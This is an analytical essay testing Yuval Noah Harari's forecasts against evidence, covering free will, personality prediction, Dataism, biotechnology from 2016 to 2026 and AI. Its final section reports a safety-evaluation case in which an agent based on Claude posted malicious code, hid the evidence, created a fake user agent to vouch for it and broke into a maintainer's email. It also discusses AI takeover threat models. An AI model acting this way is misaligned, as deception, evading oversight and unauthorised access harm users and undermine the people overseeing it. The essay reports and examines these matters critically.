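A compatibilist will say that people's desires can be their own even if they didn't choose them from nothing, and that is a good answer to Harari's claim that liberalism rests on a myth. But it doesn't make people harder to predict or steer. Anyone who knows a friend's tastes can often predict what she will order in a restaurant, and that doesn't make her choice less free. McCay thinks that undetermined choices would set some limit to how well machines could manage us, but he concedes that fairly good predictions might be enough. So none of the views of free will in this dispute rules out the forecast that people will hand over their decisions.

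### What Facebook Likes reveal

Harari relies on *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) to show that machines may soon know people better than they know themselves. The study's 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire and let the researchers see which Facebook pages they had liked. A program learned which Likes went with which traits. People who liked Salvador Dalí, for example, tended to score high on openness to experience. The researchers then compared the program's predictions with how friends and relatives judged the volunteers' personalities.

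The program's judgements had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own questionnaire scores, and those of Facebook friends had one of 0.49. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. According to *Computers using digital footprints are better judge of personality than friends* (2015), a University of Cambridge press release, the program needed a certain number of Likes to beat each kind of judge:

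| Judge | Likes needed |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or flatmate | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Husband or wife | 300 |

The average user had about 227.

These results are impressive, but they are weaker than Harari's argument requires. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, as *Toward Psychoinformatics* explains for an earlier study of Likes. Here the share is about 31 per cent for the program and 24 per cent for friends, so both missed most of the differences between people. The friends also answered only ten questions each, which gives a rougher measure, although the researchers found that the friends' judgments were about as accurate as those of human judges in earlier research.

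More importantly, the researchers treated people's descriptions of themselves as the correct answer. Suppose Dan thinks he is easy to get on with, but his sister knows he isn't. The program learns from people like Dan and predicts that he will call himself agreeable, so the test marks it right and his sister wrong. A test like this can't show that a machine knows Dan better than he knows himself, because it uses Dan's own opinion as the standard.

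Harari does cite one result that seems to go further. He writes that the algorithm judged such things as participants' substance use more accurately than the participants did themselves. But the researchers were comparing how well two sets of personality scores, one from Likes and one from the questionnaire, predicted substance use and other outcomes. For some outcomes the scores from Likes did better, so Likes can predict someone's drinking better than a personality test can. This doesn't show that the algorithm can judge how much people drink more accurately than they can themselves.

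### Handing over decisions

In Luckbox's *A Future Without Free Will*, Harari argues that it used to make sense for people to follow their hearts, because no priest or secret policeman could see what went on inside them. He expects that to change once sensors in or on the body feed data to powerful computers. Narayanan replies that bodily signals don't reveal emotions without context, since a heart may beat faster because of an old enemy, a new lover or a cup of coffee. This objection is strong against a bracelet that records only pulse and temperature, but weaker against a phone that also records where its owner is, whom she is with and what she has just drunk.

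People may hand over decisions to a machine that has no understanding of who they are. Harari told Thompson that drivers blindly follow navigation apps such as Waze and have lost the ability to find their own way. Waze can give directions by analyzing traffic, without any understanding of the driver. But the driver still chooses the destination, and Harari's forecast requires machines to choose that too.

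His medical example has the same gap. Harari (2016), in *Big data, Google and the end of free will*, describes the actress Angelina Jolie, who learned from a genetic test in 2013 that she carried a dangerous mutation. She felt well, so the warning came from a calculation rather than from her body. Doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent, and she had both breasts removed. The calculation gave the risk but not how to weigh it against the operation, and other women with the same mutation have chosen regular scans instead.

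Thompson imagined a program that reads his body's signals on a Friday night and tells him he would be happier with a chicken salad than with the fried chicken he wants. Agreeing would make him healthier, but he worried that after enough such decisions "I" would have disappeared. Harari said there had never been a true self to lose. *Homo Deus* supports this with research on colonoscopy patients, who remembered the pain as roughly the average of its worst moment and its last, so a longer examination with a milder ending could leave a better memory. Harari infers that each of us has an experiencing self and a narrating self, with different interests. A simpler explanation is that one person felt the pain and remembers it inaccurately. Even so, the research gives Thompson a reason to take advice, because his memory may mislead him about which dinners he enjoyed.

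### Why techno-humanism may defeat itself

Techno-humanists would answer the threat from machines by upgrading people. Harari thinks that this undermines the humanism they start from:

1. Humanists treat what people feel and want as the final source of meaning and authority.
2. Techno-humanists want the power to redesign minds, including what people want.
3. They then need some standard for choosing which wishes people should have.
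4. They can't use people's wishes as the standard, because they could change those as well.
5. So human wishes can no longer be the final authority.

Suppose an unhappy accountant dreams of being a musician. Engineers could give her the confidence to resign, or they could remove the dream. She would be content either way, so we can't use her later approval to decide which they should do. Humanists would usually advise her to listen to her inner voice, but the engineers can strengthen or weaken that voice.

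This is a serious objection to anyone who would judge an upgrade by how satisfied people are afterwards. It doesn't refute techno-humanism, because the accountant can decide by her current values, as Blackford said of enhancement in general, and refuse to lose her love of music. People already reason like this when they ask a doctor for help to stop smoking. They use some of their wishes to judge others, without having to set them all aside.

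The argument is stronger when somebody else controls the technology. If an employer had already altered the accountant's mind to make her like her job, her present wishes would be a poor guide, and she might have no way of knowing about the change. Techno-humanism therefore needs rules about who may alter whose mind.

### Dataism and what would be lost

Harari expects techno-humanism to compete with a more radical creed, Dataism. Dataists, as he describes them, believe that the universe consists of data flows and that anything is valuable only so far as it contributes to data processing. They see humanity as a single processing system with individual people as its chips. In their view, history has improved this system by increasing the number and variety of processors and connecting them more freely. Its final product will be an even better system, the Internet-of-All-Things, after which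 *Homo sapiens* will vanish. In the summary of his Cambridge talk *The Rise of Data Religion*, Harari adds that Dataists expect elections and free markets to become "as obsolete as rain dances and flint knives".

Harari describes Dataism without recommending it. Near the end of the book, he doubts that life is only decision-making and warns that Dataism may distort our view of it. He leaves readers to consider whether organisms are just algorithms, whether intelligence or consciousness is more valuable, and what will happen to society when unconscious machines know us better than we know ourselves.

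Narayanan thinks Harari isn't as neutral as he seems, because he says Dataism has already conquered most of the scientific establishment. She found that his supporting note cites four books, three of them by a music publicist, a trend forecaster and a magazine publisher. She adds that he doesn't credit the journalist David Brooks, who coined the word "data-ism". Her complaint is fair, because many scientists use computers to study life without believing that data processing is what makes it worth living.

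The Dataists' main argument for accepting replacement is that humans are superior to chickens only because they take in more data and process it with better algorithms, so a machine that did this better than humans would be superior to them in the same way. Narayanan replies that chickens take in more visual data than people do. Their eyes have receptors for violet and some ultraviolet light, and others that help them follow movement. A Dataist could say that humans process more data overall, but the more basic problem is the assumption that processing data is what makes a being valuable.

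Consciousness matters here, though it didn't for employment. A taxi firm can replace its drivers with machines that feel nothing, provided the machines drive well and cheaply. But a Dataist who says that nothing of value would be lost if such machines replaced everyone has to show that feelings have no value of their own. Harari gives good reasons to think they do. He says that anyone who thinks experience is irrelevant must explain why torture is wrong without mentioning experience. He also proposes telling real beings from useful fictions by asking whether they can suffer. A wounded soldier suffers, and so does a cow when a farmer takes away her calf, but a bankrupt bank doesn't. If the machines of the Internet-of-All-Things felt nothing, they would fail this test too, however much data they processed.

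## What biotechnology has delivered, 2016 to 2026

Harari allowed a century or two for people to upgrade themselves, so after ten years it is too early to refute him. The decade's results can still show how fast progress is on the biological and cyborg routes, and whether medical treatments are turning into upgrades for healthy people, as he expected.

### Slower gains in life expectancy

In rich countries, life expectancy at birth rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century, or three years per decade. Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, tested whether that pace, which they counted as radical life extension, had continued. They used death records from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, including Japan, Switzerland and South Korea, and for Hong Kong and the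 United States. Life expectancy rose by an average of about six and a half years over the period, a little over two years per decade, and in most of these places the gains were slowing. They concluded that no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100, unless someone finds a way to slow ageing markedly.

The slowdown is partly arithmetic. A doctor who saves a newborn adds perhaps eighty years of life, while one who saves an 85-year-old adds only a few. An adult's risk of dying also doubles roughly every eight years, so halving everyone's risk would add only about eight years to life expectancy. According to Peter Attia, a physician who writes about longevity, death rates among men in Japan would have to fall by 9.5 per cent at every age to raise their life expectancy from 82 to 83. Raising life expectancy from 85 to 150 would take about eight halvings,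 leaving less than half a per cent of today's risk at each age. Curing one disease at a time won't achieve that, because most of the people saved would soon die of something else. Olshansky and two colleagues calculated in 1990 that curing every cancer would add only about three years.

Forecasts of a ceiling on life expectancy have a poor record. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that life expectancy had repeatedly passed limits that experts had declared final, often within a few years. But Olshansky's forecast has lasted much longer. *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* recounts that in 1990 he and his colleagues predicted that life expectancy would level off at around 85, with women at 88 and men at 82. Japan is still close to those figures. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) notes that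 nobody has yet outlived Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122.

### Treating ageing itself

Olshansky and his colleagues extrapolated from medicine that treats diseases separately. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*, an article on a site that campaigns for longer life, replies that an industry working on the causes of ageing should do better than one that treated its symptoms. Animal experiments give some support. Silencing a single gene nearly doubled lifespan in one species of worm, and Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, points out that restricted diets and the drug rapamycin have lengthened the maximum lifespan of animals. But the effects tend to be smaller in longer-lived species. Rapamycin usually adds about 10 to 25 per cent to a mouse's life, and two long trials of restricted diets in rhesus monkeys gave conflicting results on whether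 the animals lived longer.

The best-known argument that people could live much longer requires only a modest first success. In 2004 Kass debated the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair on the radio. Sinclair thought medicine might lengthen life by perhaps 30 per cent, and Kass answered that modest successes often lead to much bigger ones. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) agreed with Kass on this point but welcomed the prospect that Kass feared. He argued that if a treatment gave its first users another twenty years, researchers would have that time to develop a better one, which would give the same people more time, and so on without end.

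Whether this works depends on how fast death rates fall. If the risk of dying doubles every eight years, it rises by about 9 per cent with each year of age. To cancel that, medicine would have to cut death rates at every age by about 8 per cent a year. The gains of 1990 to 2019 correspond to a fall of about 2 per cent a year. De Grey's argument shows how a modest treatment could be enough for people who received it at the right time, but it gives no reason to expect death rates to start falling four times as fast. In 2000 Olshansky and the biologist Steven Austad bet money on whether anyone then alive would still be living in 2150, and Austad said yes.

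Trials in healthy people have so far found little benefit. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, adults aged 50 to 85 took rapamycin or a placebo weekly for 48 weeks. The drug did not reduce fat around the organs, the trial's main measure, though women on the higher dose gained some muscle. The trial was too short to show whether the drug extends life.

Partial cellular reprogramming is more ambitious. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can return an adult cell to a near-embryonic state. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its specialised type and may form a tumour. Researchers therefore switch on three of the four genes for a limited time, hoping to make an old cell work like a young one without changing its type. Sinclair's group tried this in the eyes of mice in 2020. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), twice as many nerve cells survived and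 nerve regrowth increased fivefold.

Sinclair co-founded Life Biosciences, which began testing the technique in people with ER-100, a gene therapy for damage to the optic nerve. The company says the first patient was treated in June 2026 (Life Biosciences, 2026). A doctor injects a harmless virus carrying the three genes into one eye, and the patient then takes the antibiotic doxycycline every day for eight weeks to keep the genes switched on. The trial will include up to 18 people, according to the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech (2026), twelve with glaucoma and six who have lost sight because too little blood reached the optic nerve. The first three received the lowest dose. By day 56, two showed signs of improvement on a visual field test, and none had a serious side effect. The trial's safety board has since allowed three times the dose for the next group (Red Star News, 2026).

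The word "may" is justified in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026). In this kind of test, patients press a button when they notice a point of light, and their scores vary from day to day and improve with practice. Nobody yet knows whether the gains will last without the antibiotic. Safety is also uncertain because the switch may leak and keep the genes slightly active. The researchers will follow patients for up to five years.

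If ER-100 works, it will be a treatment rather than an enhancement, because it would restore lost sight. Life Biosciences chose the eye partly because a drug injected there mostly stays there, and it says it is working on one disease at a time. Rejuvenating a whole body would require delivering the genes to nearly every organ, at doses that suit very different cells. The trial is the first real test in people of a method that might slow ageing, but it has no bearing yet on how long anyone lives.

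### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can ask a laboratory to test a few cells from each embryo. For some years laboratories looked mainly for missing chromosomes and single-gene diseases. They can now also add up thousands of small genetic differences into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or the chance of a common disease. Companies sell these scores for embryos, but *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* records that professional societies have warned that the method isn't ready for clinics.

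The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is roughly

gain = σ × r × √½ × m.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait in the population, which is 15 points for IQ. The correlation between score and trait is r, so r² is the share of the trait's variation that the score explains. The factor √½ is included because the genetic variance among siblings is only about half that of the population. The expected highest value among n random draws from a bell curve is m standard deviations above the mean, where m is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred.

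Suppose a score explains 5 per cent of the variation in IQ. Then r is about 0.22, and 15 × 0.22 × 0.71 comes to about 2.4 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos gains 2.4 × 1.54, or about 3.7 points, and the best of a hundred gains about 6. The ninety extra embryos add little because each new one is less likely to beat the best so far. A more accurate score helps more:

| Share of variation explained (r²) | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
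|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 8.4 points |
| 33% | 7.1 points | 9.4 points | 15.3 points |

The last row is close to a ceiling for scores built from common genetic differences. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern used the same share of variation and found an upper limit of about nine points from ten embryos.

In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score out of five would add about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height. They also tested the method on 28 large families with adult children, and the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven. Many parents could therefore choose the wrong embryo even if the average gain is a few points.

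Newer scores explain more, but they predict less well within families. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues used data from three million people to build a score that explains 12 to 16 per cent of the differences in years of schooling. Only about half of the association remained once they allowed for the parents' genes. Parents with genes that favour schooling also tend to raise their children in ways that favour it, and any embryo they chose would get that benefit. If r falls by half, the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos also halves, from 3.7 points to 1.8.

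Companies promise more. In 2024 The Guardian reported on secret recordings in which staff of Heliospect Genomics, an American company, said that choosing among ten embryos would gain more than six IQ points. By the formula, that gain requires a score that explains at least 13.5 per cent of the variation in IQ *between sibling embryos*, judged on the same scale. The company charged up to $50,000 to analyse a hundred embryos, but many IVF patients get only a handful, and some of those won't lead to a birth.

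Selecting embryos against disease is easier to justify as medicine, but the benefit depends on how parents use the scores. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, calculated that discarding only the embryos with very high risk reduces disease risk little, while choosing the embryo with the lowest risk can produce a large relative reduction. For a rare disease, the absolute benefit may still be small, since halving a 1 per cent risk spares one child in 200. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, found mostly modest differences between a couple's embryos and did not support using the scores on their own in everyday care.

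Selecting embryos for IQ changes which child is born. The same parents could have had that child by luck, and the child will almost certainly be within the normal human range. Selection isn't quite enhancement, because it doesn't raise anyone's capacities, and it isn't treatment, since no embryo is ill.

Harari's route to superhumans repeats embryo selection over generations. In 2014, Carl Shulman and Bostrom described how a laboratory could do this. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and choose again. Each generation would take about six months because no embryo would have to grow into an adult first. They estimated a gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos once, up to 65 points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten. Their first figure is three times the one calculated above because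 they assumed that a genetic score could account for half the variation in IQ.

Farmers have shown that repeated selection can push a trait far beyond its original range. When researchers in Canada raised a 1957 breed of chicken and a 2005 breed on the same feed, the 2005 birds grew to more than four times the weight. Modern broilers also have weak legs and strained hearts, which fits Fukuyama's warning about traits being connected. Selecting for intelligence raises further problems, because no test can measure an IQ of 230, and a genetic score derived from people today may be useless for predicting the effects of gene combinations that none of them has.

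Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but no one can yet make usable human eggs in the lab. In September 2025 a group in Oregon reported making 82 egg cells with nuclei from human skin cells and fertilising them. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes.

### Editing genes that children inherit

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025) describes the outcry that followed. The edit was meant to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had the virus, but clinics could already prevent a father from passing it on by washing his sperm. The embryos were healthy, so the edit could at best have protected the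 girls from later infection, as a vaccine would. But it did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people, and some cells may have carried different changes from others. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years.

Researchers have since improved the tools. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used it to treat a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a rare and often fatal liver disease. They had designed the therapy just for him in about six months. It was meant to treat his disease rather than enhance him, and he can't pass the changes on to children because they were made in his liver cells.

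A team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University tried base editing on two-cell human embryos and published the results in June 2026. The team targeted genes that affect cholesterol and blood disorders. One intended change reached about three-quarters of the embryo's cells, according to *Gene Editing in Human Embryos Advances With Base Editing Techniques*. Leaving about a quarter of the cells unchanged is a serious fault, since those cells might form the organ that needed the edit. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of heritable editing, noted that the researchers called clinical use premature.

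Changing intelligence would be far harder than repairing one faulty gene. Okbay and colleagues found almost 4,000 places in the genome associated with schooling, and the typical one was associated with a difference of 1.4 weeks of schooling. Adding a year would take about 37 edits, even if every variant caused the difference associated with it. If each edit independently succeeded in three-quarters of cells, only about one cell in 42,000 would have all 37. Better tools could solve that part of the problem. If each edit worked 99 per cent of the time, about 69 per cent of cells would have them all. But an editor would still need to know which of several neighbouring DNA letters causes each effect, which isn't necessary for predicting schooling from a genetic score. Many of these genes also influence other traits.

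Disease may be an easier target for gene editing, because some rare variants have large effects. Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in 2025 that editing about ten well-chosen variants could greatly reduce a person's lifetime risk of illnesses such as heart disease and Alzheimer's. The calculation assumes that researchers know the causal variants and that their effects simply add up. If the calculation proved right, edited people would be unusually healthy, a result somewhere between prevention and enhancement, but most would have much the same minds as unedited people.

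Several American startups want to edit embryos for patients. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced one in 2025, initially called Manhattan Project, and replaced it in March 2026 with Origin Genomics, which targets severe inherited diseases. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company was still testing its technology in September. Another startup, Preventive, says it wants to establish whether the technique is safe. A third, Bootstrap Bio, has expressed interest in raising intelligence.

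American rules stand in their way. NPR (2025) reported that the rules prohibit editing embryos that could become babies. The main obstacle is a clause that Congress has renewed since 2015, which stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any such trial. Tie has suggested using state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients take unapproved drugs. The Center for Genetics and Society describes this plan as an end-run around the federal rules. The plan looks legally weak, because legislators wrote those laws for patients who were already ill. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and that none explicitly allowed them.

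The companies also have few potential patients. Most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing is necessary only when every embryo would inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have the same recessive condition. Harari expected treatments for the sick to lead to upgrades for the healthy, as happened with Viagra. But the market for treating embryos is so small that investors who want a large business have a reason to pursue editing healthy ones from the start.

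### Implants and the speed of thought

A brain-computer interface records neural activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, put its first implant in a person in January 2024. According to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), more than 30 people had received the implant by late November 2026, and the company had permission for a larger trial of the kind that normally precedes approval for sale. Researchers will follow the participants, all severely paralysed by the nerve disease ALS, for two years. Other groups have been implanting similar devices since 2004, though a review counted only 67 recipients worldwide up to the end of 2023.

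Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, is paralysed below the shoulders and moves a cursor by thinking about it. In July 2026, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost (2026), Neuralink showed a participant driving a powered wheelchair and adjusting its seat by thought. But most of the implant's threads in Arbaugh's brain slipped out of place within weeks of the operation, and engineers had to rewrite the software to recover the lost performance.

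Brain implants are treatments that partly restore what patients have lost. For recipients, the alternative is no control at all, but Harari's forecast calls for a comparison with people who have working hands and voices, and the implants still perform worse. Neuralink reported that Arbaugh reached about 8 bits per second, a measure that combines speed with accuracy, while its own engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, describes speech implants as approaching the pace of natural conversation. The two best-known results, both from 2023, were 62 and 78 words a minute, while people normally talk at about 150 or 160. A system at the University of California, Davis, later reached 97 per cent accuracy, at a slower speed.

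Musk hopes for much more. In *The Merge*, Vance sets Arbaugh's story beside Musk's belief that humans and machines will become one. Musk thinks people exchange information with computers too slowly, through their fingers, and could keep up with AI if they had a faster connection. But in 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people produce around 10 bits of information per second in almost every task they studied, such as typing, speaking, playing video games or solving puzzles. If thought itself is the limit, bypassing the fingers won't help much. The same would be true of Bernal's brain in a cylinder. A defender of Musk could answer that these tasks all end in deliberate actions, and that an implant might one day transmit images or feelings that people can't put into words, though no device does this yet.

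Enhancement is more likely to come from devices that put information into the brain. In 2018 a team led by Robert Hampson recorded the activity of memory cells in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains, then stimulated the cells with the patterns that had accompanied successful recall. The patients' scores on a memory test improved by about 35 per cent. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have repaired a deficit rather than enhanced normal memory, and surgeons have had no good reason to try it in healthy people.

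Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, have a longer record, with roughly a million fitted since the 1970s. They let many deaf people follow a conversation, but music often sounds poor, and people with good hearing don't ask for them. Nearly fifty years of profitable treatment has not produced an upgrade, because a healthy ear still works better than the device. A brain implant for healthy people would have to outperform a healthy brain by enough to justify opening the skull.

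### Two centuries at the present pace

Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries rose by about 0.22 years per calendar year between 1990 and 2019. At that rate, an average of 85 would become 107 in a century and 129 in two, and it would take almost three centuries to reach 150. The gains are slowing, so reaching these ages would take even longer.

Two centuries would allow about seven human generations. If every couple chose the best of ten embryos using a score that explained 5 per cent of the variation in IQ, and each generation gained the full 3.7 points, the average IQ would rise by 26 points. That would be a huge social change, but about 4 per cent of people already score at least that far above today's average. Every couple would also have to use IVF, which accounted for fewer than 3 per cent of American births in 2023. Current gene editing and implants would add almost nothing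 to the gain, because nobody has used either to raise a healthy person's abilities above the human range.

The results of the past decade support predictions of better medicine and, perhaps, a slow shift within the existing human range. They give little support to predictions of a new kind of human, by any test of humanity. Harari's timetable depends on inventions that don't exist yet, such as safe reprogramming of the whole body, human eggs grown from stem cells, or an implant that improves a healthy memory. But two hundred years leaves a lot of time to invent them. In 1826, European and American surgeons still operated without general anaesthetic, and nobody had shown that germs cause human disease.

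AI might shorten the wait. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and that people might live to 150 as a result. There are early signs of faster laboratory work. In 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences used a language model to redesign two of Yamanaka's reprogramming proteins. In laboratory dishes, cells given the new versions produced markers of reprogramming at more than fifty times the usual level. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts how changing a single letter of DNA will affect gene activity, knowledge that embryo editors lack.

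Testing whether a treatment extends life or raises adult intelligence takes decades, however quickly the treatment is designed. To find out whether a drug given at 60 lets people reach 130, researchers have to wait seventy years, unless they find a measurement that reliably predicts survival much sooner. Candidates include chemical marks on DNA that change with age, but nobody has shown that lowering such a reading makes a person live longer. A child edited for intelligence in 2030 would not take an adult IQ test until the late 2040s. Parents or governments might go ahead without waiting for the results, but they would be experimenting on children.

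AI could speed up human enhancement most through repeated embryo selection, because ten generations in a dish might take five years instead of nearly three centuries. The first children would still need about twenty years to grow up. AI capable enough to make all this possible within a decade might take over most human work before those children reached adulthood.

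## Artificial intelligence and Harari's change of emphasis, 2018 to 2026

In *Homo Deus*, intelligent software was the boldest of three ways humans might produce their successors. Biotechnology has since advanced slowly and AI very fast, and Harari's emphasis has shifted toward AI accordingly. In October 2026 he told a London audience that the present was potentially the most important moment in the evolution of life, because people were creating something "not even organic". He now says much less about upgraded humans, and he has lost the detachment that some reviewers of *Homo Deus* disliked.

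### From irrelevant voters to artificial agents

*21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) dealt mostly with present problems. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay from the same year, Harari related his idea of a useless class to political history. The people who made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions were vital to the economy but had no political power. He thought many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016 were in the opposite position, because they still had votes but feared that the economy would soon stop needing them. But retired people, who had no jobs to lose, were among the strongest supporters of both.

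After chatbots became popular, Harari turned to language. In an essay for The Economist, he argued that AI had "hacked the operating system of our civilisation" by learning to produce words, sounds and images. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* dates the essay to April 2023 and quotes his suggestion that AI might write the sacred texts of new cults. In an interview with the IMF (2024), he called money the most successful story ever told because nearly everyone believes it. In *Homo Deus*, machines gained power by reading people's bodies and brains. Gaining power through stories is a much shorter route because it requires no sensors. But people also accept money because governments demand taxes in it and shops take it, and an AI can't provide either by writing a better story about money.

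Harari published *Nexus*, a history of information networks, in September 2024. Its guiding image comes from Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't stop it. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* quotes the lesson Harari drew from the poem, "never summon powers you cannot control."

His main point since then has been that AI is an agent, not a tool. In July 2026 he told El País that a knife can't decide whether to cut salad or murder someone, whereas an AI in a drone could choose which building to hit. His other example was AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with a move that commentators first took for a mistake. But AlphaGo was only partly an agent, because it worked out for itself how to win at Go, but engineers had given it that goal and it could do nothing except play.

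Newer systems can choose among far more ways to carry out a task. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a case that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in Toronto in November 2026. During a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When people got in its way, it hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code, and broke into the project maintainer's email. "Tool" is a poor word for such a system because, although people set the task, the agent came up with the lies itself.

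### A ten-year warning

In August 2026 Harari told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, that AI would take over within ten years if the race continued to accelerate. He added that this was not inevitable, because people were still in control. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports from the same interview that humanity may have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028. Two months later the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa asked him how much time was left, and he said that nobody had any idea. The ten-year figure is therefore a rough guess, but a forecast for 2036 is much easier to check than one for 2200.

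Harari describes how AI might take over through finance, without a robot army. Finance is already so complicated that few people understand it, but AI can handle the mathematics easily. In his scenario, people let AI make more financial decisions, and it invents instruments that no human can follow. When the market next crashes, a president's advisers can say only that it has collapsed and that the AI recommends an action they can't explain. Harari compares people in this position to cows, whose lives depend on cheques and shares they will never understand.

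The first steps are plausible, but people can keep authority over things they don't understand. In 2008 hardly any ministers understood mortgage securities, yet governments took over banks and rewrote the rules. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7 per cent in a day, and this crude rule stops even algorithms that trade far faster than any person. But somebody has to restart the market afterwards, and if nobody could run the economy without the AI, the power to switch it off would be much less useful.

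Harari now proposes policies as well as scenarios. In *Homo Deus* he only wondered whether an algorithm might own a transport empire, but he now wants governments to deny AI legal personhood and ban AI systems from posing as humans, according to cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI*, a summary of the Economist interview on a Taiwanese financial site. He also urged American voters to ask candidates whether they would slow the AI race. He told Ressa that he was not asking for a halt to AI, which could do a lot of good in medicine and transport. His advice was "don't race to superintelligence", a race he considers unsafe and almost religious, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

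Harari is particularly impatient with people who call the outcome inevitable. He accused Elon Musk of contradicting himself by predicting an AI takeover in ten years while worrying about civil war in Britain in twenty. That is a little unfair, since someone unsure what will happen can sensibly worry about both. Harari's better point is that talk of inevitability excuses the people driving the race. The same complaint applies to his own remark in *Homo Deus* that nobody knows where the brakes are.

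### Chickens, infants and atomic scientists

Ressa mentioned whistleblowers who say that companies can't control their own models. Harari answered with an argument that he treats as close to a law of nature:

1. No less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one, in history or in evolution. Chickens don't control humans.
2. If the race continues, AI is likely to be at least as far above humans as humans are above chickens.
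3. So humans will not control AI.

He makes the same inference in the Economist interview. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, he said that AI would probably surpass us intellectually within ten years and therefore take control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is more careful, telling the Toronto audience that there are "not many examples in nature" of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent.

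Harari's first premise is false if taken literally. *Ophiocordyceps*, a tropical fungus with no brain, infects an ant, makes it climb a plant and bite into a leaf, then kills it and scatters spores from its body. Harari could fairly reply that this is a single method of control that took millions of years to evolve, and that an ant can't study the fungus and invent a cure. People trying to control a superintelligent machine would have far less time, and the machine would be much more intelligent than an ant.

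Human infants are a more hopeful example. In 2025 Hinton pointed to the mother and her baby as the one good model of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. A baby can get fed by crying, but it can't stop a vaccination that way. It influences its parents but can't overrule them, and it does well only because they care about it. If AI systems cared for people in this way, people might be safe and happy, but the systems would make the important decisions.

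Institutions come closer to real control. The American government kept authority over the physicists who built the atomic bomb, though few politicians could have followed their work, and in 1954 it stripped their former leader, Robert Oppenheimer, of his security clearance. This control consisted of the power to dismiss, defund and prosecute. It worked because other physicists could replace Oppenheimer, soldiers and officials obeyed the government, and he was only somewhat cleverer than the people who judged him. A superintelligent system would depend on people for electricity and chips, at least at first. There might also be rival systems, but they would help people only if they didn't cooperate with one another.

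A system's ability to resist human control also depends on the kind of intelligence it has. A chess program can beat any grandmaster, but the grandmaster can still close it because it can only play chess. To resist control, a system has to be good at planning, persuasion or breaking into computers. The agent in the British test was trying two of these.

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. By this standard, humans would need lasting authority over a much cleverer agent whose aims may differ from theirs to keep control. None of the examples of the fungus, the baby and the chess player shows such authority. The government's power over physicists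 comes closest, but the difference in intelligence was small.

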